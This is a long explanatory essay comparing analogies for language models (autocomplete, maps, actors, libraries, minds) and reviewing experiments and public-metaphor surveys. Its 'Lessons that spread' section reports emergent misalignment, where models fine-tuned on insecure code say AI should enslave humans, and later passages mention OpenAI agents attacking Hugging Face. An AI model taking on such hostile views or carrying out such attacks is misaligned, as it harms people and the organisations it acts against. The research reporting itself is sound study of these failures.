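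Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square a player can move to, and it received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

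The researchers then tested whether the network's internal activity represents the board. They trained a probe, a small second model that takes in this activity and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activity, was wrong on more than 20% of squares. A slightly more complicated probe was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

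A complicated probe may compute part of the board itself rather than read it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by labelling pieces "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. A linear probe was then right on up to 99.6% of squares. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared such probes with summaries of the game that record who played where but ignore every change of colour. It concluded that the case for an internal board is strongest when pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours".

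Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, so Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses it. They altered the network's activity until the probe gave a different colour for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which the training games could not have contained. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" pattern to the activity. *MetaOthello* (2026) used models trained on several sets of rules and found that patterns from one probe worked nearly as well in place of another's.

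Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. They suggested that it uses shortcuts at that stage because most empty squares are legal moves. Changing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves, so it seems to use the shortcuts alongside that representation.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a more serious limit in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They took models already trained on Othello and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them a little further, on new tasks that depended only on the board. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) scored 0.70, and one without the earlier Othello training scored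 0.71. The Othello training also made the first transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The models tended to lump together boards that allow the same next moves.

These results are compatible. The altered boards show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose moves, but a model can have such a board and still not use it when it learns something else. None of the four comparisons predicted the board. Neither fragments nor the stored copy easily explains the result with the missing opening, and a switchboard has no obvious place for 64 squares between the moves it receives and the move it makes. Tolman's map control room comes closer than any of the four.

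### Good directions and a tangled map

Tolman tested his rats by blocking the route they knew. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same test to language models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random wandering. For journeys that were not in its training data, the first model gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

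The researchers then tested whether the models had learned the streets. If two routes lead to the same corner and the taxi has the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the wandering model 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the wandering model's routes, they had to add streets that pointed the wrong way and streets that passed over others. They got a much cleaner drawing from real-map routes with random errors added at the same rate as the model's.

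Vafa and colleagues showed why this matters by sometimes replacing the turn a model had chosen with a random legal one. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of the shortest-route model's journeys that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes average about 40 turns. If the test routes were similar, only about a third of them would have included a detour, so a single detour must usually have been enough to make a journey invalid. The wandering model's journeys were still valid 74% of the time when each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced.

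Judging a model by whether its next move is legal can hide such failures. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

But a model can have a good map even if the drawing of it is bad. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the wandering model and found a good map. They could read the taxi's current corner from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of corners. When they put the pattern for one corner into the network and gave it a move, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next corner for 76.6% of streets. They also found a pattern for the direction of the destination,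 which they call a goal compass. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

They traced the illegal turns to crowding. The model packs more than 4,500 corners into a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. On long journeys of a kind it had rarely trained on, the signal for the true corner weakened, and the pattern for another corner could replace it. Strengthening the correct signal, or removing the noise around it, prevented many of the illegal turns. These errors depend on how the patterns overlap, which is probably why random errors did not produce the same tangled drawing.

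Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the wandering model fails when its route changes, but they seem to have misidentified the cause. Their explanation may still be right for the shortest-route model, which Beckmann and colleagues did not examine in as much detail. That model had only 12 layers, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra layers helped substantially on this task.

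The autocomplete analogy best predicted the behaviour of the shortest-route model, which did well on journeys that resembled its training data and failed after one odd turn. The fragments analogy would have predicted much the same. Neither analogy would have led anyone to look for a map and a compass in the other model, which had the same task but more varied training routes.

### Orbits without gravity

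A model can also learn a rule that works for its training task but is useless for a closely related one. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of planetary orbits. Kepler described the orbits' shapes, and Newton later explained those shapes by a force that also accounts for much else. The researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

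They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. It did badly, even on our own solar system. To see what law its answers implied, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program returned a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of simulated systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m)), where m is one of the masses, instead of Newton's GmM/R². The same program recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and speeds.

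This comparison is a little unfair to the orbit model. In Newton's equation GmM/R² = ma, the planet's mass m appears on both sides and cancels, so a heavy planet follows almost the same path as a light one. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other. The paths therefore contained almost no information about a planet's mass, and no learner could have recovered the force exactly from paths alone. That may explain part of the nonsense, but it does not explain why the fine-tuned model gave different answers for orbits whose masses, positions and speeds were very similar.

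*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says it is still unclear why the law of gravity failed to appear. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The law can therefore be learned from such data with enough help. The autocomplete analogy again predicted the result best, since a system that only continues sequences does not need forces. A system that had only stored its training data would have failed much earlier, on the first new solar system.

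### Facts that run one way

Large language models sometimes fail to make generalisations that a person would make. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of about a thousand celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they took the parents it had named correctly and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time.

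Tom Cruise is much more famous than his mother, so perhaps the web rarely mentions her first. To rule out this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned models on sentences about invented people. After GPT-3 trained on sentences that gave a description and then a name, it correctly completed new versions in the same order 96.7% of the time. When it was given the name and asked for the description, it was right essentially never. When the training sentences gave the name first and the model was then given the description, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

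The training method explains much of this. Training on a sentence that names Tom Cruise before his mother raises the probability of her name after his, but nothing in next-token prediction directly raises the probability of his name after hers. A capable model can usually reverse the sentence if a user puts it in the prompt, so the models did not lack the logic.

Researchers have since found ways round the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva and colleagues largely removed it in their tests by training models on text in both directions, with names kept intact. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues trained a model to fill in missing tokens in any order. It beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model overall, at supplying the previous line of a poem. The curse looks like a result of learning one-way statements from left to right rather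 than a limit on neural networks in general. A chatbot that can search the web may also find the answer without having learned it, so the problem is harder to notice in current products.

The switchboard analogy, in the form psychologists used, predicts this result because a connection from one cell to another does not carry signals back. A real telephone line does, as Pearson warned his readers. The autocomplete analogy also predicts the result, because autocomplete only continues text forwards. The stored-copy analogy predicts the opposite, since anyone with the text can search it for either name.

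### Lessons that spread

Fine-tuning can also change far more than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. On eight selected questions about topics other than code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

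Two controls narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so training on code alone was not responsible. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code also did not change in this way when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The change must therefore have depended on what the insecure code implied about whoever supplied it.

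Later work supports this reading. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns of activity that became stronger after such training, including one linked to morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made an affected model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo most of the damage. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so it is not limited to code or large models.

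*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) offers an explanation for why a model trained only on examples of bad code can become harmful in general. Turner and colleagues tried to train models that gave bad medical advice but were otherwise normal, and succeeded only when they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. For the same size of change in the weights, becoming harmful in general fitted the training examples better than giving only bad medical advice. This is much like the explanation of grokking, in which a solution that covers every sum needs smaller weights than one that covers only the training sums. Training favoured the more efficient solution in both cases, which led to correct addition in grokking and to hostile answers to questions about history and marriage in emergent misalignment.

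Neither a stored copy nor a set of fragments predicts this, because 6,000 pieces of flawed code contain no opinions about enslaving humans. If the network were like a switchboard, training would have changed only the lines it used. The autocomplete analogy explains the result better than its critics might expect. If a text contains deliberately sabotaged code, its author is probably malicious, so a system that continues the text as that author would should be malicious on other subjects too. However, this argument is easier to make after seeing the result, and it would also have to explain why most of the answers stayed normal.

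### What the scores of 2026 show

All of these experiments used small networks or models from 2025 or earlier. By September 2026 the best systems had come close to full marks on some of the hardest tests of unfamiliar problems. One such test is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now scored 97.6%. The model then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in June 2026 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

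The other is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to find out how an unfamiliar game-like environment works by acting in it. People can solve all of the environments, but the best AI score when the test came out in March 2026 was 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) gives two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The model was the same in both tests, and the difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, keeps a record of what has happened and carries out its moves. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The 99.9% score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's record of the game. Both scores therefore measure the weights and the harness together. The lower score is better for comparing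 Astra with its rivals, while the higher one is the better guide to what someone can get out of it with the right software.

Scores like these are strong evidence against the idea that a model only looks up stored answers or joins short runs of familiar tokens. They also largely refute the dismissive use of "autocomplete", which implies that a system does poorly on any problem unlike its training data. The solution to a particular problem could still have been in the training data, but that is a poor explanation for scores on a new game whose rules the system has to discover as it plays.

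The scores are much weaker evidence of how Astra gets its answers. A taxi model can find the shortest route 97% of the time and still get lost after one wrong turn, and a model can predict orbits almost perfectly without learning anything like the law of gravity. Astra may have general methods, a very large number of narrow ones, or some of each, and any of these could produce the same score. To find out which it has, researchers would have to find the representation they suspect it uses, change it, and see whether the answers change to match, as they did with Othello-GPT. OpenAI has not released Astra's weights, so for now only its own staff can run this test.

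## Do comparisons with minds, actors or libraries explain more?

Anyone without access to a model's weights has to judge it by its behaviour, and most people are used to judging the behaviour of other people. The field's vocabulary also encourages them to treat the model as another mind. In the National Education Policy Center's *AI … Minding Our Language*, Neil Selwyn summarises a 2024 *Science* essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the metaphors people use for AI. He reports that many of the most common terms compare software to a mind, including "neural network", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence".

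Mitchell discussed seven metaphors in an interview with the podcast Many Minds (2026): the stochastic parrot, the blurry JPEG, a role player, a crowd, a cultural technology, an alien and a mirror. Unlike a JPEG, a role player or an alien can respond to something new, so those two comparisons might explain more.

### Brains, students and aliens

The word "neural" is partly right. Brains and neural networks both consist of many units that signal one another, and both keep at least some of what they learn in the strength of the connections. But the word is misleading about how those connections change. In Hebb's theory, cells that are active together strengthen their own connections. In a language model, a separate program calculates which weights to change after each prediction, and by how much, as Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026).

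The word "learning" fits neural networks in the most important respect, because examples can improve a network's answers to questions that were not among them. But the word also suggests a student who remembers being corrected, whereas a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If a user shows it three examples of a pattern, it will often continue the pattern, but the next user starts with the same weights. Mitchell adds that people look for information, try things out and care what happens, while a model in training predicts the next word of a text that someone else has chosen.

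The comparison with a student is most misleading when a model passes an exam. If a law graduate passes the bar exam, we expect her to cope with a case that was not on it. That expectation depends on facts about people, for example that nobody can memorise thousands of books. Mitchell points out that tests designed for people rely on such unstated assumptions, which may be false for a language model. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. By Bartha's conditions, this is a critical difference between the graduate and the model, so passing the exam does not justify the same expectation of the model.

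A system can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell describes a network that identified malignant skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. In another study she cites, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the answer, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. All the models did substantially worse on problems with these details added. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result does not show how often current models make this kind of mistake.

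The comparison with a mind predicts that a model with one skill will also show, on new inputs, the related skills that a person would have. Mitchell says this prediction is often wrong, and that people now call the uneven pattern "jagged intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Astra's later scores on unfamiliar problems suggest that the gap has narrowed. But a system with uneven skills can do very well on a particular test, so the scores do not show that its skills have become even.

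The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield defends the comparison with minds in his book *These Strange New Minds*. Mitchell, reviewing it in the TLS (2025), quotes his "Duck Test", which says that if something swims and quacks like a duck, we should assume it probably is one. Summerfield accepts that these minds are strange. People learn about spiders by reading about them and by seeing them, while a model trained only on text can only read about them.

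Mitchell replies that people are too quick to see a mind behind fluent language. In the 1960s, users of the chatbot Eliza often believed it understood them, although it only fitted their words into templates such as "Tell me more about X". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, but does not claim that every such impression is wrong. The Duck Test also depends on experience. People know what else to expect of an animal that quacks because they have seen many ducks, but they have much less experience with machines that write well.

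Comparing a model to an alien avoids the assumption that it will respond as a person would. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote in 2023 that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could talk to us. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, describes a popular drawing of a shoggoth, a mass of tentacles and eyestalks behind a human mask, meant to show how weird language models are. *Against LLM Reductionism* calls the inside of a model more alien than human and warns against assuming that something cannot happen there.

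Ethan Mollick (2024) finds it easiest to work with AI by treating it as "an alien person", though he admits that the analogy is imperfect. Nobody has met an alien, so the comparison has no known relations to carry over to AI. It is a reasonable warning not to expect a human answer to a new question, but it gives us no reason to expect any other answer in particular.

### Actors and simulators

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an actor. Before the user types anything, the software gives the model a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, like the opening of a play. The model then continues the text with something that assistant would be likely to say. This comparison lets us say that the character believes Paris is the capital of France without claiming that the model believes anything.

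Comparing a model to an actor explains some confident mistakes. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and it cannot look anything up or find out the date. If a user asks who the world champions are, it may say France, who won in 2018. The model is playing a well-informed person in 2018, who would have given that answer, rather than one today, who would know the current champions or admit to being unsure.

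The role-play account also explains why the same model can give a bad answer and then a good one. In *Janus Simulators* (2023), Scott Alexander retells the story of a user who got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question and got a smart one. If the model had been doing its best the first time, rephrasing the question should not have helped. On this account, the model had been continuing a text in which someone asks a question, and such texts often contain stupid answers. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot give the right one.

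Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it does not settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model may never choose one. Suppose its answers so far describe an animal that is bigger than a dog and lives on farms. When the player gives up, the model names a horse. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a cow, which fits the earlier answers equally well. If it had chosen the horse at the start, it would have named a horse both times.

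The comparison with a mind would have predicted the wrong result here. But Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes, and many current models write out long reasoning before they reply. Some models may also commit without notes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done when it planned a rhyme. Even then, it had two rhymes ready, as an improviser might keep two ideas open.

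Shanahan and colleagues took part of their account from *Simulators*, an essay that a writer called Janus posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022. Alexander explains its main analogy this way: GPT determines how texts unfold according to the rules and genres of language, much as physics determines how events unfold, and the characters are things that happen in the simulation. A comment on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes Janus as saying that GPT role-plays but is not a role-player. There need not be anyone behind the mask, which rules out the shoggoth in the drawing.

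Both comparisons do more to explain which answer a model tries to give than how it is able to give it. An actor can play a surgeon convincingly without being able to operate. If a user asks a model to play a careful accountant and add 37 and 48, the role-play account predicts that it will aim for the correct answer, but whether it gives 85 depends on whether it can add. Shanahan and colleagues assume at this point that the model "has generalised well from the training data", which is what needs explaining. The physics analogy has a similar gap. It does not explain how training finds the laws, and Vafa and colleagues' orbit model did not find a consistent one.

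The role-play paper also covers only base models, which have not had the later training that makes one character much more likely than the others. Its account still seems useful for chatbots that have had that training. It explains why some models became hostile after training on insecure code much as the autocomplete comparison does, with a malicious character in place of a malicious author.

Role-play can still do harm. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does so starts to look "a little moot". Likewise, if OpenAI's agents had only been playing hackers, their attack on Hugging Face would have been just as real.

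### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that it is a mistake to treat an AI model as an individual. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model learned from, and with the workers who rated its replies. Like a library, the model gives people access to what others have written.

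It also condenses and reorganises that information, as markets and bureaucracies do. A shopper does not need to know about a bad harvest in Brazil, because the price of coffee reflects it. Condensing loses information, which sometimes matters. Farrell and colleagues argue that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the 2008 crisis was building.

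From this comparison, Farrell and colleagues predict that models will be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in those that are rare or new. Farrell and Shalizi explain in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that training for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare cases to get better ones in common cases. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training questions about a medicine concern adults and the other ten concern infants. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart does best by always giving the adult dose. It is then right 99% of the time but wrong about every infant, and it may give no warning.

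A real library would not support this prediction, because its catalogue has no card for a book that nobody has written, while a model will answer almost anything. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) explains that a model can respond sensibly to a prompt that was not in its training data because it treats some contexts that look different as similar. This is the same kind of explanation as the kernel formula, and like the formula, the library comparison does not explain how a model learns what to treat as similar.

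Shalizi also claims that language models are not reasoning or planning systems. The experiments on rhymes are evidence against this for at least one model, and the comparison with institutions does not depend on it. He describes how, in January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tested a program that proved theorems in logic before their computer had arrived. They wrote the parts of the program on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children (the youngest was nine) and some graduate students. Each person carried out one part when called on, and together they proved the theorems. A group can work out a proof even if some of its members do not understand it, so calling a model a social technology does not show that it cannot reason.

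*Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* gives a better reason to think that models only pass on what people have discovered: children are better than language models at finding new causal relationships. But that finding is older than Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a similar ability.

Shalizi joked that worrying about language models becoming uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. The attack on Hugging Face took place the following year, and a card catalogue cannot carry out an attack. Farrell and colleagues had accepted that later systems might be more like agents, but thought such systems were very far off. The attack fits the comparison with a bureaucracy better than the comparison with a library, because bureaucracies can do harm that nobody in them intended.

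The choice of comparison also affects arguments about copyright. Mitchell notes that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person learning from textbooks. That defence would not work if the model were compared to a library full of pirated copies. IGC Publishing's *The Language of AI* (2025) fairly objects that Mitchell's *Science* essay criticises the comparison with a reader without proposing another way to settle the question.

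### From language models back to people

Some people also reason in the opposite direction, from language models to human minds. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named after the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. People who hold this belief reason that if a machine can talk like a person by predicting the next word, perhaps people talk, and even think, the same way.

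Capraro's main objection is that similar output does not imply a similar mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, got the same answer to 36 + 59 as a child who carries the one, but by a different method. Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. He objects to treating these similarities as a complete account of the mind, because that leaves out bodies, feelings and thought without words.

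Similar output does not imply different mechanisms either. Capraro himself cites research in which next-word prediction partly matched the brain's responses to language. How much language models and brains have in common is still part of the neutral analogy, and new questions are a good way to test it. For example, GPT-4 has trouble reversing facts about celebrities and their parents, so anyone who used it as a guide to human memory would have wrongly expected people to have the same trouble.

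*The brain is a computer is a brain* (Baria and Cross, 2021) quotes an earlier version of this worry from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that people who describe machines in human terms also start to describe people in mechanical ones. English speakers say that they cannot "process" something or lack the "bandwidth" for it, which fits Searle's remark that people use the latest technology as a model for the brain.

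Capraro thinks the newest version could do harm. Employers who see their staff as producers of text may find it easier to replace them, and doctors may listen to what a patient says but miss how ill she looks. He presents these as hypotheses, and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. He is also unsure who is most likely to hold it. Heavy chatbot users might be more inclined to, or they might understand the technology well enough to see the differences.

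## Do analogies change what people expect of AI?

Critics of an analogy usually assume that it changes what people believe. Mishra and Henriksen (2026), in *The Mirror and the Black Box*, arrange metaphors for AI on a scale from calculator to oracle, and argue that the choice of metaphor affects whether people trust these systems too much or use them too little. The claim is plausible, but they do not test it.

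A survey can show which comparisons people use for AI and whether those comparisons go together with trust, but not whether a comparison changes anyone's mind. Suppose a man calls ChatGPT a search engine and believes everything it tells him. He may have heard the comparison somewhere and come to trust the answers because of it. He may have trusted the answers already and thought of "search engine" only when someone asked. Or he may have only ever asked it for capital cities, which would explain both the comparison and the trust. To find out whether the comparison itself has an effect, researchers need an experiment in which they decide who hears it.

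### What people say AI is like

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works". They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Participants completed a sentence of the form "AI is like … because …" in a box that blocked pasting. The researchers also discarded 276 answers that were suspiciously similar to ChatGPT's, which left 11,790.

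Software turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and sorted about 80% of the answers into 50 clusters. The researchers then merged the clusters by hand until they agreed on 20 groups. For example, they formed the group "synthesizer" from a cluster about a chef combining ingredients and one about stringing ideas together. The table shows 11 of the 20 groups.

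| AI is like a | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| tool | 10% | no clear change |
| brain | 10% | no clear change |
| search engine | 9% | fell |
| assistant | 8% | rose |
| robot | 8% | rose |
| computer | 7% | fell |
| mirror | 4% | fell |
| synthesizer | 3% | fell |
| teacher | 3% | rose |
| friend | 2% | rose |
| thief | 0.5% | no clear change |

Autocomplete, the parrot and the blurry JPEG are missing from the 20 groups, although one person wrote that AI is a computer that predicts the next word and has no understanding. The synthesizer group is closest to the collage analogy, but its examples, such as a painter with canvas and brushes, sound more like praise than criticism. Only 57 people called AI a thief. The autocomplete analogy may mainly mislead people who read and write about AI, if it misleads anyone.

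Cheng and colleagues also used software to score how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI sound. Over the period, human-like comparisons became 34% more common and the average score for warmth rose by 41%, while that for competence fell by 8%. The software made some odd judgements, such as scoring "Shoddy thief" as warm. An average over thousands of answers can still be useful despite mistakes like that, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

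The direction of the change is easier to believe, because "teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common while "computer" and "search engine" became rarer, and those counts don't depend on the scores.

Different people answered each month, so the data cannot show why the comparisons changed. People may have picked up the way others talk about AI, or they may have started using products that behave more like assistants. The mix of comparisons has probably changed again since August 2024, when Cheng and colleagues stopped collecting answers. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28% of American adults had heard a lot about chatbots that month, and 44% had by February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues at the Pew Research Center also asked 5,119 adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots,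 8% named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*, and 3% named search engines.

### A database, a script or a person

The metaphor people give when asked may not match what they believe about how the software works. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about those beliefs more directly. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the answers. The table adds what each belief, taken literally, would imply about how AI handles a question nobody has asked before.

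| When a chatbot answers, it is | Share who chose this | So a new question should get |
|---|---|---|
| looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | no answer |
| guessing the next words from learned patterns | 28% | an answer that may be wrong |
| following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | no answer, or a stock reply |
| passing on what a person in the background writes | 6% | whatever that person can manage |

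Two-thirds of the public chose an explanation on which a chatbot could not answer anything new. Yet a chatbot will write a poem about a user's own cat if asked. Regular users have plenty of chances to notice this, but 44% of them also chose the database explanation and only 27% chose the next-word explanation, almost the same as everyone else. Either they had not thought through what a database could do, or they ticked the option that sounded closest without believing it in any detail. In both cases, their informal explanation of how the technology works may have little influence on what they ask a chatbot to do.

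The survey's correct answer, about the next words, is incomplete because it describes only the training task. The database answer is partly true of chatbots that can search the web. Lin would say that the database answer describes the product, while the next-words answer describes the model inside it.

People were similarly confused about how chatbots learn to write. Only 39% said the system had read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for it.

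The blog post suggests that people who think of a chatbot as a database will trust its answers too much, because they think it retrieves verified facts. This worry is reasonable, but the survey did not test it. Its finding that only 51% of people knew that a chatbot can make things up is hard to interpret, because the question seems to have depended on understanding the word "hallucination", which 21% took to mean that the AI creates images in its mind. Some of them may know that chatbots invent things but not know the jargon. In April 2026 YouGov found that only 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew what "LLM" stands for, but a person can use a large language model sensibly without knowing this.

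### Do people who call AI a friend trust it more?

After giving their metaphors, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they would use it in future. Those who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less.

These links were modest. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and people's use of AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained a further 6%, leaving 79% unexplained. The figures for willingness to use AI were slightly lower. The best single predictor of both trust and willingness was how much a person already used AI.

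Groups that give more human-like comparisons do not always trust AI more. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like comparisons than men but trusted AI less. Older people also gave more human-like comparisons than younger people, but they trusted AI more.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show what causes what. Someone may call AI a friend because they already trust it. The order of the questions is another complication, because someone who has just written that AI is a thief may feel obliged to say they distrust it.

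### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change an opinion comes from a study about crime, not AI. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Two versions gave the same facts, but one called crime a beast and the other called it a virus. People who read the beast version were more likely to want tougher enforcement, and people who read the virus version were more likely to want social reform.

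Gentner's theory of analogy would predict this. People hunt a dangerous animal, but they look for the source of an infection and try to stop it spreading. If readers carry those relations over to crime, they should reach different conclusions about what the city ought to do.

But the effect has been hard to reproduce. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and did not find it. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people for their views before they read anything. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments that did find an effect. Together, the results suggest that any effect is fairly small and depends on the details of the experiment.

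That makes the crime studies a weak basis for confident claims about AI. Mishra and Henriksen cite Thibodeau and Boroditsky's research to show that metaphors matter, and so do Cheng and colleagues.

### A toddler who books flights

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested metaphors for one chatbot. They told four groups of participants that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and gave a fifth group no metaphor. Everyone then used the bot to choose a holiday from Montreal, with flights and a hotel.

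Khadpe and colleagues had hired customer-support workers to type the bot's replies, without telling them which metaphor the participant had seen, so the service was equally good in every group. The final sample was 140 participants, after they excluded 13 who suspected the bot was a person, often because of a typing mistake or a slow reply.

The table compares the two metaphors that imply low competence (the toddler and the teenager) with the two that imply high competence. Ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

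| | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People expected more of the bot when it was described as a professional than as a toddler, but after using it, they rated the "toddler" higher. Those who expected a toddler were pleasantly surprised, while those who expected a professional were less forgiving when the bot did not know something. In a second experiment, which tested five metaphors with about 20 people each, willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the trained professional.

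People given no metaphor expected a usability of 2.99, almost as high as people whose metaphor suggested competence. So the toddler and teenager metaphors lowered expectations, but the executive and professional metaphors hardly raised them.

Even a company that wants satisfied customers has reason to be careful about calling its product a toddler, because low-competence metaphors may put people off trying it. In a third experiment, 80 other people rated how likely they were to try each bot, without using it. The average rating was 2.95 for the high-competence metaphors and 1.50 for the low-competence ones.

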